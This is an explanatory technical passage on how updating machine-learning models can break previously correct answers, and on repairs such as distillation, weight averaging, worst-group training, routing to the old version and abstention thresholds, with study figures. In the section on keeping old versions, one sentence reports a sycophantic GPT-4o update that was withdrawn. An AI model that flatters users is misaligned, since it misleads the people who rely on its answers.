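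*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proposes two conditions for accepting a self-modification. The change must improve results on independent data by more than a set margin, and it must keep the system within a fixed limit on the complexity of the patterns it can learn. If the data always come from the same mix of cases, each accepted change lowers the true average error with high probability. Because this guarantee applies only to the average, every change could meet both conditions and the system could still get worse at rare cases such as emergencies.

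## Keeping the gain without the loss

A developer who finds a loss can try to repair the new version, or keep both versions and choose between them for each request. In the worked example, the ideal result would succeed on 92% of everyday questions, like the new version, and in 95% of emergencies, like the old one.

### Training the new version to agree with the old one

Distillation trains one model to imitate another model's outputs. Plain distillation copies the old version's mistakes along with its successes, so Yan and colleagues proposed focal distillation in 2020, which puts more emphasis on the successes. For each training example, it minimises

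ordinary error + *w* × difference between the two versions' outputs

where *w* is 6 if the old version got the example right and 1 if it didn't.

They tested this on an image classifier that they trained twice with the same design and data. Ordinary retraining caused negative flips on 6.44% of the test pictures. Focal distillation cut this to 2.35% and raised the error rate by only 0.18 percentage points, to 30.47%. When the new classifier was also larger and had more training data, the method cut flips from 3.56% to 2.44% but raised the error rate much more, from 23.81% to 27.90%. For every 100 pictures, it avoided about one flip and added about four errors.

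*MUSCLE*, from researchers at Apple, adapts the idea to language models specialised for one task. It trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, on top of the new model. When the adapted model predicts the next token correctly, training pulls its probabilities towards the new model's; otherwise, training pulls them towards the old model's.

When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, the adapter cut negative flips on a multiple-choice test of language understanding by 40%, from 10.3% to 6.1% of questions. Accuracy also rose from 72.9% to 79.5%, so total errors fell by 24%. Part of the drop in negative flips therefore probably comes from the new model being more accurate overall, rather than from closer agreement with the old one. The adapter helped much less when the new version was far more accurate than the old one. In the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, flips on the same test were slightly more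 common with the adapter than without it.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) deals with image classifiers that have to learn new classes. Adding classes narrows the margin by which an old class outscores the others on its own pictures. During training, the method adds a fixed bonus to every new class's score, so the classifier can recognise a picture from an old class only by giving that class a score high enough to beat the bonus. When the bonus is removed after training, the old classes keep a wider margin.

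In Ricci and colleagues' ImageNet test, the old classifier was trained on 500 classes and the new one on all 1,000. The bonus alone would have raised overall error from 32.88% to 34.13%. To prevent this, they also train the classifier to imitate both the old version and an ordinary new version, which the developer has to train as well. The full method reduced negative flips from 9.15% to 6.09% and left overall error almost unchanged, at 32.76%. It relies on a fixed list of classes, so it doesn't apply directly to a model that writes free text.

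### Averaging the two versions

A cheaper repair is to average the two versions' parameters, which researchers also call weights:

averaged parameter = *α* × old parameter + (1 − *α*) × new parameter

The result is the new version when *α* = 0 and the old version when *α* = 1. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, tried this on small models that sort short texts into categories. In one test, the old version sorted voice assistant requests with 81.8% accuracy, and the developer then obtained 50% more training data.

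| New version | Accuracy | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| Trained afresh on all the data | 83.4% | 3.3% |
| Trained further from the old version | 83.2% | 2.8% |
| Average of the old version and the further-trained one | 83.4% | 1.4% |

The averaged model takes no more computing power to run than a single model, and the developer can try many values of *α* without retraining. But the two versions must have the same design and similar weights. The model trained afresh ended up about three times as far from the old version as the further-trained one did, and most averages of it and the old version were inaccurate. When the update added a new category to a news classifier, averaging produced no fewer flips than training a model afresh.

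Results for larger language models are mixed. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training finished models further for a special field, found that averaging the retrained model with its earlier checkpoint recovered most of the general ability lost in that training. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found that such averaging did not reliably prevent forgetting. *CapTrack* (2026) tested several ways of combining a Llama model with a copy trained on legal text. With each method, giving the legal copy a larger share improved legal performance but moved the model's other abilities further from the original. *ACLArena* (2026) combined several specialised checkpoints and found no fixed set of shares that preserved strong performance on all its tasks.

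An imperfect compromise can be worth having. Suppose an average of the two versions in the worked example succeeds on 91.5% of everyday questions and in 90% of emergencies. Compared with the old version, it gains 14,250 everyday successes per million requests and loses 50 emergency successes. The break-even ratio rises from 54 to 285, which means many more people could accept the compromise.

### Changing what training rewards

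Ordinary training minimises the average error, in which emergencies barely count. Worst-group training minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst. If *L*ᵢ(*θ*) is the average error in scenario *i* for a model with parameters *θ*, the objective is

minimise over *θ*: the largest of *L*₁(*θ*), *L*₂(*θ*), …, *L*ₙ(*θ*)

Researchers usually write this as a contest over weights:

minimise over *θ*, maximise over *q*: *q*₁*L*₁(*θ*) + *q*₂*L*₂(*θ*) + … + *q*ₙ*L*ₙ(*θ*)

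where the weights *q* are not negative and add up to 1. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains why the two forms agree: the most damaging choice of *q* puts all the weight on the worst group.

The objective would not fully repair the new version in the worked example. Training would concentrate on emergencies until their failure rate fell from 40% to 20%, the rate for specialist questions. Emergencies would then no longer be the only worst group, so their failure rate could settle at 20%, well above the old version's 5%. A better target for an update is to minimize the largest increase in any group's failure rate since the old version. The failure rate rose 35 points for emergencies and not at all for specialist questions, so training would keep concentrating on emergencies until they were no worse than before.

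*FinRegQA-EU* (2026), a paper on answering questions about financial rules, reports that in earlier work, worst-group training significantly improved accuracy for the worst group while slightly lowering average accuracy. But the gain depends on several conditions. Someone has to label the training examples by group, though *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) notes that the finished model doesn't need the labels. The groups also have to match the situations where the model got worse. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups problems by difficulty, which would not protect performance on emergencies if they were spread across the difficulty levels. And if a large model already gets every training example right, no group does worse than the others in training, even if the model fails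 on new emergencies.

Training can also become unstable. When Jiang and colleagues put all the weight on the worst class of pictures, that class improved, another became the worst, and accuracy kept swinging. To prevent this, they give every class a minimum weight.

The most direct way to give a scenario more influence is to add training data for it. In the worked example, suppose again that the training data has the same mix as real use and that error is the failure rate. The two versions would then have the same weighted error if each emergency counted about 54 times, which is the break-even ratio. A developer who thinks a failed emergency is 350 times as bad as an ordinary failure could count each emergency 350 times. A model is more likely to memorise cases that are repeated, so varied new cases are better than copies, and doctors may have to write or check them. Retraining on extra data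 can also cause new negative flips, as it did in the voice-assistant test.

### Sending each request to the better version

A router is a program that sends each request to one of several models. In the worked example, a router that sent every emergency to the old version and everything else to the new one would keep all 19,000 extra everyday successes and avoid all 350 emergency losses.

A real router will misroute some requests. If it sends one emergency in five to the new version, that is 200 emergencies per million requests. The new version's success rate on emergencies is 35 points lower, so 70 of the 350 losses remain. The classifier described earlier catches 90% of emergencies but also flags 1% of other requests. Using it would leave 35 losses and give up 190 of the everyday gains.

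| Router | Everyday successes gained | Emergency successes lost | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, new version answers everything | 19,000 | 350 | 54 |
| Misses one emergency in five, no false alarms | 19,000 | 70 | 271 |
| Misses one in ten, flags 1% of other requests | 18,810 | 35 | 537 |
| Perfect | 19,000 | 0 | None |

A person who thinks a failed emergency is 350 times as bad as an ordinary failure would reject the router that misses one in five emergencies and accept the one that misses one in ten. These figures assume the missed emergencies are typical. If the router misses the vaguely worded ones, and the new version is especially bad at those, more of the losses will remain.

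The router should send a question to the old version even when there is only a small chance that it's an emergency. Sending an everyday question to the old version loses 0.02 successes on average, while sending an emergency to the new version loses 0.35. If a failed emergency is 350 times as bad as a failed everyday question, catching one more emergency is worth misdirecting up to 6,125 everyday questions.

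Routing by scenario works here because the losses are concentrated in a scenario that a classifier can recognise. When losses are scattered, the router has to predict which individual answers will get worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, from August 2026, tested whether signals such as the new version's confidence in its answer, and several measures of how differently the two versions treat the same text, can predict this. It used six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and two tests each of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

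The study scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a random negative flip as riskier than a random other item. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The new version's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, while comparisons between the versions helped more often on harder mathematics and code. Combining signals rarely worked better than using the best one alone.

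The scores also overstated how well a router would perform. On MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 among questions the old version had answered correctly. A router can't identify those questions, and the score across all questions was 0.59 to 0.63.

The researchers then sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version in three cases, judging the risk by comparing the two versions. This caught 27% to 31% of the negative flips, compared with 10% for a random choice. But it also sent back requests that only the new version could answer, so overall accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points. The best result amounts to about three programming problems, and the researchers had picked the signals they used to judge risk after seeing the data. The comparison also requires running both versions on every request and access to their internal probabilities, which most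 customers don't have. A developer is therefore better off sending scenarios with a measured loss to the old version than trying to predict individual failures.

### Judging the repair

Repairing a model changes it again, so the repair can also break correct answers. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, Zhang (2026) started with a model that answered questions about pictures but often guessed when no answer was possible, and compared ways of teaching it to decline. One method lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 0.37 points, but that was the net result of losing 62 correct answers and correcting 41 wrong ones, out of 5,626 questions.

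Zhang instead sets a limit on lost correct answers, then chooses how readily the system declines to answer. A separate program estimates how likely each question is to be answerable and replaces the model's answer with "none of the above" if the estimate falls below a threshold. With a limit of 0.5% on the data used to set the threshold, the system lost 8 correct answers on the test, and the share of unanswerable questions it rightly declined rose from 54.6% to 74.1%. At the program's default threshold, that share was 92.2%, but the system lost 298 correct answers. This kind of repair can't correct a wrong answer to an answerable question, but the only way it can harm a right answer is by withholding it.

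The developer should compare a repaired model with both the old version and the unrepaired new one. The first comparison shows whether the loss is gone, and the second shows how much of the gain the repair removed. Both comparisons need fresh test items, as any retest does.

A low negative flip rate is not enough, since an exact copy of the old version has no flips and no gains. Agreement can also preserve the old version's mistakes. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, imitating the old classifier only where it was right reduced flips from 6.44% to 5.25%. Imitating it equally on every example, including its errors, reduced them to 3.90%, so copying mistakes was part of what made distillation work. *MUSCLE* favours repeating an old error over making a different one, because users may have learned to work around the old one, but it warns that biases could pass to the new model in the same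 way. In the worked example, either perfect agreement on emergencies or perfect routing would keep the old version's 50 failures per million requests.

### Leaving the old version available

If a few customers bear most of the loss, the easiest solution may be to let them stay on the old version. The symptom-checking service described earlier, where a tenth of requests are emergencies, does better overall with the old version, so it can use that version for every request and doesn't need a router. This approach requires no retraining, and each customer can decide how much the rare losses matter to it. Keeping the old version available also makes a bad release easier to undo, as when OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

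Providers still have reasons to retire old models. A model takes up memory on expensive chips even when few people use it, and *MUSCLE* notes that holding two versions of a large language model in memory is often infeasible. But a company that runs 200 copies of the new version could add two of the old one with about 1% more hardware, while a hospital that runs a single copy would have to double its hardware. Each version also needs its own monitoring and security fixes.

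A customer that depends on an old version should therefore run its own test cases through that version several times before the provider withdraws it, and keep the answers. The customer can then compare later versions with the one it relied on, even if the provider's tests use a different baseline.
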